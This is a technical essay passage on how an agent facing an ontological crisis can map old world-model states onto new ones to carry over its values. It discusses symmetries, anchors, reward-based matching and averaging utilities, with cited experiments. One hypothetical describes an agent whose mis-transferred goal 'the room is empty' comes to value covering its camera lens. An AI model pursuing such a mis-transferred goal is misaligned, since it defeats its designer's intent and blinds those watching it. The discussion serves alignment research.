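Recordings of what follows what can only improve the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities. The theorem already assumed that the agent knows those probabilities perfectly, so even unlimited recordings would leave it with the same exact maps. With a short recording, one map usually fits slightly better than its mirror image, because chance makes the estimates at the two ends of the corridor differ. This is worse than a visible tie because the agent may mistake the difference for evidence. The difference shrinks towards zero as the recordings lengthen.

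Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, test whether more computing could help match the colours that two observers see, given only how different each observer finds each pair of colours. This is a Gromov-Wasserstein problem, and they prove that any relabelling that preserves all the differences leaves the objective value of a match unchanged, whatever the sample size or optimiser.

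Xu and Kanan tested nine hues at equal steps around a colour wheel. In one standard geometry of colour, rotating the wheel by a ninth of a turn preserves every distance between the hues. Raising the number of random restarts from 5 to 320 reduced the average displacement of the colours only from 0.638 to 0.623. Nine irregularly chosen colours, with the same noise and procedure, matched correctly at every setting. The solver worked on the wheel too, returning an exact rotation or reflection with an objective value of 0.0000 in each of 300 repetitions. Adding more hues would not have helped, since with up to 72 equally spaced hues, some badly wrong match still had an objective value of exactly zero.

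Xu and Kanan took 93 internal representations from 12 vision networks and matched one half of each representation's units to the other half, where they knew the right answer. With the equally spaced hues, 75% of the matches were badly wrong, compared with 2% for nine colours chosen in advance to avoid symmetry. The networks, the number of colours and the solver stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the symmetry of the hues caused most of the failures. An agent in an ontological crisis can't use this remedy, because it can't choose which states its world has.

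A symmetry in a simplified model may not exist in the system it represents. People's judgements of the same nine hues were not symmetric, and rotating the hue wheel produced a mismatch of 0.26, compared with at most 0.003 in the idealised geometry. With people's judgements, the solver found the true match every time, given enough restarts.

### When there are infinitely many exact maps

There can be infinitely many symmetries. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a method that trains a network to turn observations into lists of numbers, or codes. Training encourages successive observations to have similar codes, and the codes as a whole to follow a standard bell curve in every direction. If the world's hidden variables z also follow such a bell curve and drift at random, the best possible network produces codes h(z) = Qz, where Q is some rotation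 or reflection. In simulations with up to 2,048 hidden variables, the codes recovered the variables almost perfectly apart from Q.

Every such Q is a symmetry of those dynamics, because the drift is the same in all directions. The orbit of a state is the sphere of all states at the same distance from the centre. Every exact map preserves a utility function only if the function depends on that distance alone, so some exact maps would not preserve a preference for a large first variable.

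Klindt and colleagues reach the same condition by studying planning. They prove that if no rotation alters the costs, an agent that plans in the learned codes with its costs unchanged finds the same plan as one that knows the true variables. In their test with a simulated two-joint arm, plans made in the codes were about as good as plans made in the true joint angles. But the goal in that test was a picture encoded by the same network, so it rotated with the codes, which a utility function written for the old codes would not do.

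In that theory the agent only watches. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add actions that the learner knows by name. If z changes to Az + Ba plus noise under action a, their learner recovers the states and the effects of the actions up to a common Q. Conversely, every Q reaches the lowest possible training loss, because the predictor can turn with the codes:

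F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa.

Two training runs on the same world can thus end with states that differ by a rotation, so an agent that only retrained its model could face a small ontological crisis. The named actions would help it match the old states to the new ones. If those actions together can push the state in every direction, only one rotation fits both learned models. If the agent also had to guess how the actions pair up, it might again find several rotations that fit.

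### What trained systems do with a tie

A tie in theory might be harmless in practice if training reliably settled on the natural map. Experiments show that it often doesn't.

Fickinger and colleagues used their Gromov-Wasserstein imitation method to train a simulated walker from one demonstration by a simulated cheetah that had learned to run. The walker is an upright two-legged figure whose states and actions differ from the cheetah's. With some random seeds it learned to run forward, and with others it learned to run backward, although the task was only to run forward. They had expected this, since the distances their method uses do not distinguish the two directions. Even so, the walker reached walking speed sooner than one that an ordinary algorithm trained on the running reward.

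They remark that running the method with several seeds makes it possible to find an optimal policy. That works for someone who can see which way the walker should go, but an agent transferring its values would have no such check. The experiment is weaker evidence about dynamics, however, because the method ignores transitions, and a walker's knees and feet differ front to back. A step-by-step test of the dynamics might have told the two directions apart.

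CycleGAN, which learns to translate images without matched pairs, fails in a similar way. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) explain this in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space* using *measure-preserving automorphisms*. These are one-to-one maps m from a collection to itself that leave the probability of every set of items unchanged. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then m(x) = 1 − x is one example. Another is any rotation about the centre of a bell curve in several dimensions that has the same spread in every direction.

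If a translator G and its return translator F have zero loss, then so do G∘m and m⁻¹∘F. The discriminator losses don't change, because m preserves all the probabilities, and the round trip still returns every point to itself. Moriakov and colleagues also prove the converse, that any two perfect translators differ by exactly one such m. This result parallels the theorem about exact maps, with frequencies in place of dynamics.

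Visit frequencies usually constrain the map less than the dynamics do. In the corridor, they allowed all 24 pairings of the cells, while the dynamics allowed two. If every cell were visited with a different frequency, the frequencies would single out one pairing, but this works only for models with separate states. Moriakov and colleagues prove that any collection with a continuous part has non-trivial automorphisms. Photographs surely form such a collection, since they vary smoothly in lighting and size.

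To test whether networks learn these maps, they trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into itself. At each step the system drew two random batches of digits and treated them as two different collections. CycleGAN learned to permute the digits, for example by swapping 2s and 6s, instead of learning the obvious solution, the identity, which leaves every image unchanged. A separate network revealed this by classifying the digits before and after translation. If a network can separate which digit an image shows from the style of the handwriting, then any of the 10! (about 3.6 million) permutations of the digits is nearly as good as the identity, and would be exactly as good if all ten digits were equally common.

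A second experiment translated between two types of brain scan. Moriakov and colleagues flipped the trained networks' output from left to right and measured it again:

| | Original output | Flipped output |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, on test scans | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Agreement with the true scan, first direction | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| Agreement with the true scan, second direction | 26.2 | 15.6 |

The agreement is a signal-to-noise ratio, so higher is better. A flip that ruins the translation barely changes the loss. Here the networks found the right orientation, probably because their design passed image details straight from input to output, unlike the digit network's. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that a network's architecture, not the loss, keeps such errors from being more common. If an agent relied on this, its values would depend on an engineering detail.

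Newer methods have not removed the problem. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on translating MNIST digits into digits turned by 90 degrees, a task that a plain rotation solves. Systems that only matched the two collections often produced a different digit, and their average errors ranged from 0.60 for CycleGAN to 0.81. A method that was also given one correct pair had an error of 0.20. The problem also occurs without adversarial training. In *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, Shrestha and Fu (2025) show that flow matching, which gradually moves one collection onto the other without a discriminator, also turned photographs of faces into cartoons of unrelated people.

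None of these image experiments involves transitions, so they can't show how often matching by dynamics goes wrong. They do show that when several answers are perfect, a network may well end up with one that no person would choose.

### Whether a mirrored map does any harm

Someone who transfers policies could reasonably object that this ambiguity doesn't matter for their purpose. A symmetry preserves all the dynamics, so a policy transferred with the wrong exact map should work as well as one transferred with the right one.

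This is true when the reward shares the symmetry, as the definition used by van der Pol and colleagues requires. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), a homomorphism that respects the reward preserves the expected future reward of every policy it carries over, not just the best one. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and merges each orbit into a single state, so that there is less to learn. In the square grid, this would merge the four corners into one state. Merging them loses nothing if the corners are equally good, but if only one of them is good, the task can no longer be expressed.

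*Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) looks for symmetries of the dynamics alone, as value transfer must, and the corridor shows how much depends on the difference. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step spent in cell 4, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent's expected discounted reward from each starting cell is:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
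| True map | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Reflected map, by the agent's transferred values | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| Reflected map, by the true reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent estimates an average of about 8.6 over the four cells under either map. Measured by what its designer wanted, however, the reflected map lowers the average from 8.6 to 0.25. If the reward had been 1 at both ends, the reflected map would not have lowered the average.

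In Fickinger's experiments, the ambiguity did no harm in the mirrored maze, but it caused problems for the walker because the reward for running forward did not share the symmetry.

A more philosophical version of the reply is that if nothing in the dynamics distinguishes the two ends of the corridor, there is no fact about which one the old goal meant. Xi and Bloem-Reddy have some sympathy with this. They point out that talk of recovering the "true" hidden variables presupposes that such variables exist, and they prefer to ask whether a model is good enough for its intended use. For prediction, either labelling of the corridor is good enough. But the agent will end up at one end, and the designer wanted it to be the right-hand one. The transition structure does not record which end that is, because matching by structure discards the states' names.

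## The view that outside information must choose the map

If two models share a symmetric transition structure, no method of matching can determine which end of the agent's corridor is the right-hand one. The agent then needs an *anchor*, meaning outside information that ties a particular state, action or observation in one model to one in the other. Nearly all the successful experiments had one. De Blanc's two corridors shared a sensor, most of the robots in Zhang and colleagues' tests shared their motor commands, and Kim and colleagues' learners knew which tasks the demonstrations had in common.

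Anchors aren't free, since a person, a sensor or a log has to supply them, so it matters how many the agent needs.

### How many anchors fix the map

Every one-to-one exact map is the true map φ followed by some symmetry σ of the old model. Suppose the agent learns that new state s corresponds to old state t, so that φ(s) = t. The map σ∘φ sends s to σ(t), so this anchor rules it out unless σ(t) = t. A set of anchors leaves only the symmetries that keep every anchored old state in place. If none of these symmetries moves any other state, the anchors determine the whole state map.

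| Model, with unnamed moves | Symmetries | Anchors that fix the whole map |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 2 | any one cell |
| Corridor of five cells | 2 | any one cell except the middle |
| Ring of six cells | 12 | two cells that are not opposite each other |
| Five-by-five grid | 8 | one edge cell that is neither a corner nor a midpoint, or two neighbouring corners |
| Hall with k identical rooms | k! | k − 1 rooms |

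Anchoring the middle cell of the five-cell corridor doesn't help, because the reflection leaves that cell in place. In the ring, anchoring one cell rules out rotations, but the reflection through that cell still swaps its two neighbours. A second anchor rules out that reflection unless it is directly opposite the first, in a cell the reflection also leaves in place. Naming the moves would also rule out the reflection, since it swaps clockwise with anticlockwise. In the hall, the agent can work out the last room by elimination.

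A single anchor divides the number of possible maps by the size of the anchored state's orbit. In the grid, anchoring the centre leaves all eight maps, anchoring a corner leaves two, and anchoring one of the eight best edge cells leaves one. An anchor that rules out any maps rules out at least half of them, so 19 well-chosen anchors are always enough for a model with a million symmetries.

Interchangeable objects can need fewer anchors than the hall example suggests, because one state of a model records the condition of every object at once. With eight identical lamps, where "on" and "off" behave differently, naming the lamps one at a time takes seven anchors. Matching whole states takes only three, because three snapshots allow eight patterns, such as on-off-on, which is enough to give each lamp a different one. If the objects all have different positions, one snapshot is enough.

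Anchors also help when the new model is richer than the old one and the rival maps aren't related by symmetry. In the example with two carts and a lamp, there are four exact maps to the old corridor. Each sends a state to the first cart's cell, the second cart's cell, or the reflection of one of these. Suppose the first map is the true one. A state with the first cart in cell 4 and the second in cell 2 has the images 4, 2, 1 and 3 under the four maps, so knowing that it corresponds to old cell 4 is enough to identify the first map. If both carts were in cell 4, the same knowledge would leave two maps possible. Half of the 32 states are enough to identify the true map when used as anchors.

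### Anchors for the values alone

The agent can transfer its values without the whole map if U(σ(t)) = U(t) for every old state t and every symmetry σ that the anchors leave. If the goal is the north-east corner of the grid, anchoring that corner is enough, because the remaining reflection doesn't change any utility. If the goal is to keep one of the eight lamps lit, the agent only has to identify that lamp.

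Determining only the agent's utility can require far fewer anchored states than determining the whole map. In the theory of Klindt and colleagues, a network recovers the world's hidden variables only up to a rotation or reflection. With D variables, ruling out every rotation and reflection takes D anchored states pointing in independent directions, which would mean 2,048 for their largest simulation. But if the agent's utility depends only on the first variable, one anchored state is enough, provided that the first variable is nonzero in that state and all the others are zero. Any rotation or reflection that keeps this state in place also preserves the first variable in every other state.

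A mistaken anchor can select a wrong map that fits the dynamics perfectly. In the four-cell corridor, tying new cell 1 to old cell 4 selects the reflection, and nothing the agent observes afterwards will reveal the mistake. Extra anchors reduce this risk. If each of three anchors independently has a 10% chance of pointing to the reflected map, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

### Labels shared by both collections

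Research on unpaired image translation has produced theorems about weaker anchors. The ambiguity there comes from measure-preserving automorphisms, which rearrange a collection without changing any probabilities. In 2024 Shrestha and Fu proved that labels can rule them out. Suppose someone labels every photograph and cartoon by an attribute that translation should preserve, such as gender. The translator must then match the photographs of women to the cartoons of women, and likewise for men, instead of only matching the collections as wholes.

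Their condition is that any two separate regions of the source collection, each open, connected and non-empty, have different probabilities under at least one label. Under this condition, any invertible translator that matches every labelled part is the true one, except perhaps on a set of probability zero.

A wrong translator differs from the true one by a rearrangement m that preserves the distribution for every label. If m moves some point, it also moves a small region A around that point to a separate region B. A and B must then have the same probability under every label, which the condition forbids. Two labels can be enough, and the result is robust to small violations of the condition.

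The idea carries over to states. An agent might spend 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the day in cells 1 to 4 of its corridor, and reverse these proportions at night. Overall it spends equal time in every cell, so the total frequencies don't distinguish the cells. With the labels "day" and "night", each cell has its own pair of frequencies, which fixes the map without the dynamics. If the dynamics are available too, the labels only have to rule out the reflection, and a slight preference for one end by day would be enough.

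The labels must mean the same thing in both models. If the agent confused day with night, it would get the reflected map.

Training may also fail to use the outside information it is given. Shrestha and Fu (2025) tried to add labels to flow matching, which moves points gradually. In a test with two labelled clusters, the straight paths for the two labels crossed halfway. The method learned an average velocity at the crossing, which sent each cluster to the other's destination. Shrestha and Fu had to give each label its own curved path, which the system learned before the flow.

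### When one aligned pair is enough

Labels for every image are a lot to ask. Shrestha and colleagues proved in 2026 that a single matched pair can replace them, under these assumptions:

- A smooth, invertible function g turns each source item x into its target y = g(x), and both have D coordinates.
- For every source coordinate, some group of target coordinates has that source coordinate as its only common influence.
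- The influences vary enough from item to item to exclude certain degenerate cases.
- Someone supplies one correct pair (x, g(x)), with x drawn at random from the source collection.

Among the invertible functions that match the two collections and reproduce the known pair, the method picks the one in which the fewest source coordinates affect each target coordinate, on average. By the theorem, this function equals g almost everywhere, with probability one.

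The proof first uses an existing result to show that the sparsest function can differ from g only by shuffling the source coordinates and reshaping each one separately. Matching the collections then restricts the reshaping, because only two smooth rearrangements of a continuous quantity preserve its distribution. One leaves it unchanged, and the other exchanges high and low percentiles. With D coordinates, at most 2ᴰ × D! candidates remain. The flip leaves only the median in place, and a wrong shuffle agrees with the correct one only on a set of probability zero, so a randomly drawn pair eliminates every candidate except g.

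With two coordinates, the formula gives eight candidates. For points spread evenly over a square, these are the square's rotations and reflections, the same eight symmetries as in the grid. A random point in the square almost surely lies off every line of reflection, so one anchor is enough to fix the map. In the five-by-five grid, 17 of the 25 cells lie on those lines, so a random anchor fixes the map only 32% of the time. In a 101-by-101 grid, this rises to about 96%. But in a ring of any size, every cell lies on a line of reflection, so one anchored cell is never enough.

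The step that relies on probability zero therefore fails for finite transition graphs, where each state has a positive probability. The condition on influences also has no meaning for states that are only names. It could make sense if both models describe states by lists of variables and each old variable depends on only a few new ones. Many changes of ontology don't meet these conditions. For example, the temperature of a gas depends on the speed of every molecule. The map isn't invertible either, because many arrangements of molecules share one temperature.

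But an agent that knows its dynamics may not need sparsity. In the theorem, sparsity reduces an infinite family of functions to a finite list, and the anchor can then be used to select one. In a finite model with an exact one-to-one match, the transition structure already provides such a list.

The experiments suggest that this narrowing matters as much as the anchor. In their test with rotated digits, Shrestha and colleagues switched the two ingredients on and off:

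| Training used | Translation error |
|---|---|
| Matching the collections only | 0.50 |
| Matching and sparsity | 0.63 |
| Matching and one pair | 0.65 |
| Matching, sparsity and one pair | 0.20 |

The pair didn't help without sparsity, presumably because a flexible network can get one image right and the rest wrong. The full method did better than the 2024 approach, which had an error of 0.35 even with a label for every digit. In five shorter runs, each with a different randomly chosen pair, the average error was 0.37, so the choice of pair mattered only moderately.

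On a harder task, turning outlines of shoes into rotated photographs, one pair was not enough. The error on a measure of visual similarity fell from 0.40 with one pair to 0.38 with five and 0.32 with ten. The best competing method that used neither pairs nor shoe-type labels also scored 0.38. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training and data that only roughly fit the assumptions, and they leave open what happens if the pair is slightly wrong. An agent in an ontological crisis should expect both problems.

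### Anchors as landmarks

A few known pairs can also guide optimal transport. *Keypoint-Guided Optimal Transport* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which Gromov-Wasserstein alignment preserves the shape of the data but matches every point with the wrong class. To prevent this, a person marks some matching pairs, called keypoints. The method forces the coupling to respect those pairs and matches every other point by its relation to the keypoints in its own space.

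In the corridor, for example, if the agent knows that new cell 4 matches old cell 4, it can describe every cell by its distance from that landmark, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 for cells 1 to 4 in both models. It can then compare new cells with old ones directly, so it can solve an ordinary transport problem instead of the harder Gromov-Wasserstein one. The only best match pairs cells at the same distance from the landmark, which rules out the reflection.

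Matching states only by their distances to anchors is easier, but it can require an extra anchor. In the five-by-five grid, anchoring one suitable edge cell leaves only one exact map, but distances to that cell alone don't determine the map because several cells are equally far from it. Distances to two neighbouring corners do, because together they give a cell's row and column. Gu and colleagues also combine keypoints with the full Gromov-Wasserstein objective, which compares all the other distances as well but makes the search harder again.

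New models often contain states with no counterpart in the old model, and ordinary couplings must match them anyway. The survey by Zhu and colleagues describes *partial* transport, which matches only a set share of the total weight, and Gu's group extended keypoints to this case. For value transfer, unmatched states would still have no utility, but leaving it undefined is more honest than assigning an arbitrary one.

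### The agent's own history

A person may not have to mark the pairs. Evidence strong enough to make an agent change its model will usually also indicate how the two models correspond. Special relativity replaced Newton's unlimited speeds with speeds below that of light, c, but it didn't leave physicists searching for a map. A rocket whose crew feel a constant acceleration a reaches speed at after time t according to Newton, and

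at / √(1 + (at/c)²)

according to Einstein. The two agree closely while at is small compared with c, so anyone who understood the new theory also knew what the old speeds had been measuring.

An agent can use its records in the same way. It runs the old and new models over the same log of moves and sensor readings, and the pair of states they assign to each moment serves as an anchor.

Suppose De Blanc's agent starts at the left wall of the five-cell corridor and moves right. The old model fits the readings in cells 1, 2 and 3. After one more step it predicts the right-end reading, which doesn't come, and no old state fits. If the agent instead starts at the right wall and moves left, the old model matches new cells 5, 4 and 3 with old cells 4, 3 and 2, then fails in the same way.

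| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell, coming from the left wall | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | – |
| Old cell, coming from the right wall | – | none | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the agent reaches the middle equally often from both sides, new cell 3 is half old cell 2 and half old cell 3, and each of the other cells has one partner. This is almost exactly the map de Blanc found by hill-climbing, but here it requires no search. It still depends on the sensor, whose readings both models can interpret.

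The table also shows that the records are thinnest around the evidence that caused the crisis, because the old model fails to explain the log exactly where the new one improves on it. The records contain no direct information about states the agent has never reached, and goals often concern those states. The dynamics can help there, because a few anchors among familiar states may determine the rest of the map.

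History is less reliable if the old model was often mistaken. Suppose an agent values "the room is empty", and its old model assigned that state whenever the camera image showed no one. The agent then learns from its new model that a cloth was often covering the lens at those times. Its log pairs "cloth over the lens" with "the room is empty", so it would transfer the old utility to covering the camera. The log matches new states to what the agent believed at the time, so the agent would need some way to tell which of those beliefs to discard.

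Even a well-understood theory can leave open how to translate an old goal into its terms. Suppose that before learning relativity an agent wanted two distant lamps to light at the same moment. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and the theory treats their viewpoints alike, so the equations that translate speeds don't determine which viewpoint to use. The agent's history might, if it has always kept time by clocks in one laboratory, but that information would come from the agent's own circumstances and not from the new theory.

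The method also requires a log of experience that both models can be run on. A robot that receives its predecessor's goals but has different sensors can't run the old model on its own experience unless both sets of sensors operate together for a while.

### Demonstrations and rewards

Another way to choose between maps is to show the agent successful behaviour in the new model. Chu and colleagues do this with their few expert demonstrations, plus recordings of mixed quality. The demonstrations aren't labelled with the matching states from the old model. A classifier first learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the rest. If it assigns a pair probability p of coming from the expert, that pair receives the pseudo-reward log(p/(1 − p)), so expert-like behaviour scores highly. The system then chooses state and action maps that make these scores fit what the robot learned about the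 old task.

Chen and colleagues use real rewards for the same purpose. Their system, QAvatar, starts from the old task's Q-function, where Q₀(t, b) estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action b in state t. The *cross-domain Bellman error* of a pair of maps is

ε(s, a) = |Q₀(φ(s), ψ(a)) − r(s, a) − γ E[Q₀(φ(s′), ψ(a′))]|.

Here r is the reward in the new environment, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy chooses there, and E averages over s′ and a′. The error is 0 when the old estimate for a step equals the reward the agent receives plus the discounted old estimate for the next step.

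This distinguishes the two ends of the corridor. Suppose the new environment rewards each step spent in cell 4, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent has learned to keep moving right. When it pushes against the right wall, its value estimate under the true map is 10, which equals 1 + 0.9 × 10, so the error is 0. Under the reflected map, the estimate is the value of pushing against the old left wall, which is 6.56. Since 1 + 0.9 × 6.56 is 6.90, the error is 0.34.

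Rewards also distinguish the two old routes in Chen and colleagues' three-by-three grid, one passing the treasure and one missing it, which cycle loss couldn't tell apart. Reaching the exit is worth 1 and passing the treasure is worth 0.5. (The paper's text seems to swap the coordinates of the exit and the treasure.) The Bellman loss is 0 when the agent maps the best new route onto the old route with the treasure, and about 1 when it maps it onto the other. Half of that loss comes from the step that collects the treasure, and the rest from the step before it, where the old estimate includes the reward for a treasure that the mapped route never reaches.

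The tie in cycle loss appears only if the action map can pair moves differently in different states, as it can in Zhang and colleagues' method. The new route goes up, up, right, right, while the treasureless old route goes up, right, up, right. No fixed pairing of moves turns one into the other, so if the pairing had to be fixed, the dynamics alone would be enough to rule out this match. Reflections of a corridor tie even with a fixed pairing, so they are a better example of what rewards can contribute.

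### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on performance. If the agent improves its policy for T rounds using only the old Q-function and the maps, its average shortfall from the best policy is at most

(log|A| + 1) / ((1 − γ)√T) + C × (average Bellman error),

where |A| is the number of actions. The proof assumes a finite model in which the agent may start from any state-action pair. The first term shrinks with practice, so what remains depends on how well the maps fit the rewards.

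The constant C is very large, however. It contains 1/(1 − γ)³ and the reciprocal of the smallest starting probability. In the corridor, with eight equally likely state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, C is at least 16,000. An average error of 0.001 would then permit a shortfall of 16, when the highest possible total reward is 10. The bound shows that perfect consistency is good enough, but it guarantees little when there are small errors.

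QAvatar uses the maps but also learns a new Q-function from scratch, and it gives more weight to whichever has the smaller error. In five tests it reached a set score with 44% to 73% of the steps an ordinary algorithm needed. Its final score was about 5% higher than the ordinary algorithm's on HalfCheetah and 61% higher on wiping a table. It also performed reliably when the old task was hopping and the new one was wiping a table, so a good final score is no evidence that the map makes sense.

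The Bellman error does not depend on the old model's transitions, so the maps can send a new state-action pair to any old pair with a suitable Q-value, even if they preserve no other structure. The bound therefore concerns how much reward the agent earns, and a map that satisfies it might be useless for translating any other goal.

One experiment shows the influence of the reward especially clearly. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had learned to run forward, and the new task differed only in rewarding it for running backward. Since the robot's body is symmetric from front to back, a reflected map makes the old skill useful, and QAvatar learned to rely heavily on the old Q-function. When Chen's group fixed the map as the identity instead, QAvatar gave the old Q-function little weight. The identity was the natural way to match the states of two identical bodies, but the reward favoured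 the reflection.

### The circularity of matching by reward

The problem with this for an agent in an ontological crisis is that the new model has no rewards r(s, a) until value transfer supplies them, and value transfer needs the map.

The agent can't escape by using the transferred values as the reward. Suppose it sets r(s, a) = U(φ(s)) and follows the old best policy, translated through the maps. If the maps are exact, the error becomes

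|Q₀(t, b) − U(t) − γ E[Q₀(t′, b′)]|,

where t and b are the images of s and a, and t′ and b′ are the state and action that follow them in the old model. This is 0 for every exact map, because it is just the equation that defines Q₀. The reflected map now awards a reward of 1 at the left wall and then finds that its estimates fit perfectly. So does the worthless map that sends every new cell to old cell 4 and every move to "right", since 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10.

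Demonstrations have the same problem in a milder form. An expert who can show the agent how to pursue its goal in the new model must already know what the goal means there. Demonstrations of other, simpler tasks, such as Kim and colleagues' shared tasks, avoid this circularity, provided the agent knows which task in the old model each demonstration corresponds to.

Partial rewards can also be useful without assuming the answer. Suppose the goal is one corner of the square grid, and a person can say whether a given new state is good. If the first corner is good, the agent has found its goal. If it isn't, two of the eight maps are ruled out. After at most three questions, the agent knows the utility of all 25 cells, most of which it has inferred from the old utility function and the dynamics. Asking about the centre wouldn't help, because every map gives it the same utility. The useful questions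 are about states to which the remaining maps assign different utilities, and the agent can list those states before it asks anyone.

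## The view that the values should absorb the ambiguity

An agent without an anchor could keep all the exact maps and change its values instead. The exact maps all transfer the same utilities when the old utility function is constant on orbits, so the agent could replace its old function with one that is constant on orbits. The designer could arrange this in advance by supplying a preference for utility functions that the symmetries of the dynamics leave unchanged, just as the designer had to supply a preference for smooth utility functions on the line with a hundred positions.

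De Blanc's requirements point toward this view. He wanted the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, and to be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. He can't have both in a symmetric model. Reflecting the old corridor doesn't change its transition structure, so a procedure that uses only structure must return the same map before and after. That map has to give old cells 1 and 4 equal weight, so it can't be an isomorphism, which would put all the weight on one of them.

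De Blanc's corridor avoids the conflict because it has a sensor and named moves. Without them, a map that depends only on structure and keeps each new cell within the right orbit splits new cell 4 equally between old cells 1 and 4. Value transfer then gives new cell 4 the average utility of those two old cells.

### Averages, midpoints and unanimity

Take the five-by-five grid, with a utility of 1 in the north-east corner and 0 elsewhere. Two of the eight exact maps put the prize in any given new corner. If the agent considers the maps equally likely, the corner is worth 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. Assigning it a utility of c gives an expected squared error of

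¼(1 − c)² + ¾c²,

which is smallest at c = ¼, the average over the orbit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove the general result. Among functions that are constant on orbits, the one with the smallest expected squared error gives each orbit its mean, and the error that remains is the variance within the orbits.

Other measures of error lead to other utilities. The orbit's midpoint, halfway between its highest and lowest utilities, minimises the largest possible error. The median minimises the expected absolute error, but here it removes the goal entirely.

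| Rule | Utility of each corner | Expected squared error at a corner | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ¼ | 0.19 | ¾ |
| Midpoint | ½ | 0.25 | ½ |
| Median | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

With either the average or the midpoint, the agent walks to the nearest corner, but the two rules can lead to different choices when another location also has value. Suppose the old function also gave 0.3 to the centre, which every exact map leaves in place. The averaging agent goes to the centre, since 0.3 is more than ¼. The midpoint agent goes to a corner and gets ¼ on average. The midpoint limits how wrong the utility can be, but it does not lead to good choices. The average does, because ranking plans by it is the same as ranking them by expected utility over equally likely maps.

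An agent that wants a guaranteed outcome could divide its time among the four corners. If it stays long enough in each, it spends almost a quarter of its time in the right one, whichever map is true.

A more cautious agent prefers one state to another only if every exact map ranks the first at least as high and some map ranks it higher. When only the corner is prized, this agent also goes to a corner, because no map ranks a corner below an ordinary cell, but it has no preference among the four. When the centre is worth 0.3, two maps rank a given corner above the centre and six rank it below, so the rule doesn't determine where to go.

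### A prize and a disaster in the same orbit

Suppose the old function gave 1 to the north-east corner, −1 to the south-west corner and 0 to every other cell. The orbit's average is (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0, and its midpoint is also 0. All 25 cells then have the same utility, so the agent has no reason to seek the prize or avoid the disaster. This is consistent as a bet, since a random corner is equally likely to be the prize or the disaster, but it discards the designer's strong preferences.

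The exact tie depends on the two utilities cancelling. If the disaster were worth −2, the average would be −¼ and the agent would avoid every corner.

The cautious agent can't solve the problem either. For each corner, one map makes it the prize and another makes it the disaster, so the maps never agree on whether a corner is better than an ordinary cell. If the agent stays where it is whenever the maps disagree, it may stay in the disaster. Under a stricter rule, the agent values each state at the lowest utility any map gives it. Every corner is then worth −1, so the agent avoids the disaster but never gets the prize.

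Averaging also discards information about how the corners are related. Under all eight maps, the prize is diagonally opposite the disaster. An agent that has kept the maps can ask someone about one corner. If that corner is the disaster, the opposite one is the prize, and if it is neither, asking about a neighbouring corner is enough to locate both. An agent that has kept only the averages has 25 cells with equal values and no reason to ask. So it seems better to keep the maps and average only when the agent has to act without learning more.

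### The cost of averaging

In the corridor, averaging does slightly better than picking a map at random. Suppose again that the true reward is 1 for each step in cell 4, with a discount factor of 0.9. The averaged reward is ½ at each end, so the agent walks to the nearer end. It earns a true reward of 9 starting from cell 3, 10 from cell 4 and nothing from cells 1 and 2, for an average of 4.75. An agent that picks one of the two exact maps at random averages 4.42, because it often walks to the far end, which delays any reward without making it more likely. An agent with the true map averages 8.6.

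Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, show that if the transitions are fully symmetric, averaging a reward over a symmetry group changes the best achievable value from any state and action by at most the largest change in reward divided by 1 minus the discount factor. In the corridor, the largest change in reward is ½, so the bound is 5. The value of cell 4 falls by exactly that much, from 10 to 5.

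The remedy is to use the symmetry only where it holds. The learner trains two predictors of what happens next, one that must respect the symmetry and one that needn't, and stops relying on the symmetry wherever they disagree. In grids with 10 or 30 obstacles, half of which the agent could cross for a penalty of 0.5, this learner got more reward than both a learner that imposed the symmetry everywhere and one that ignored it. The other obstacles presumably still blocked the way, in which case the transitions weren't symmetric either. An agent in an ontological crisis has no rewards in the new model, so it can't use this method.

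*Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) shows that a learner restricted to symmetric value functions still reaches an optimum if the true reward has the same symmetry and the learner makes no approximation errors. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a proof that using the symmetry of a multi-agent system can recover more accurate reward functions from expert behaviour. These results support designers who start by assuming symmetric utilities, but not when the goal already favours one corner.

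Wang and colleagues tested such a goal with a robot arm. They trained it by imitation, using a network that had to mirror its action whenever the scene was mirrored. One task was to stack a triangle on a cube, which is the same task when mirrored. The other was to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The mirroring constraint keeps the network from learning which way to push, so its success rate on that task should be no better than 50%. When a share c of the tasks are stacking, the theory limits overall success to 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates came close to that limit. An ordinary network did about equally well on every mix.

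In a further test, shades of grey marked the left and right sides of the workspace. The mirrored policy could have used the shading to tell the sides apart, but it succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for the ordinary network. Imposing a symmetry can therefore lower a policy's success rate even when the observations contain enough information to break the symmetry.

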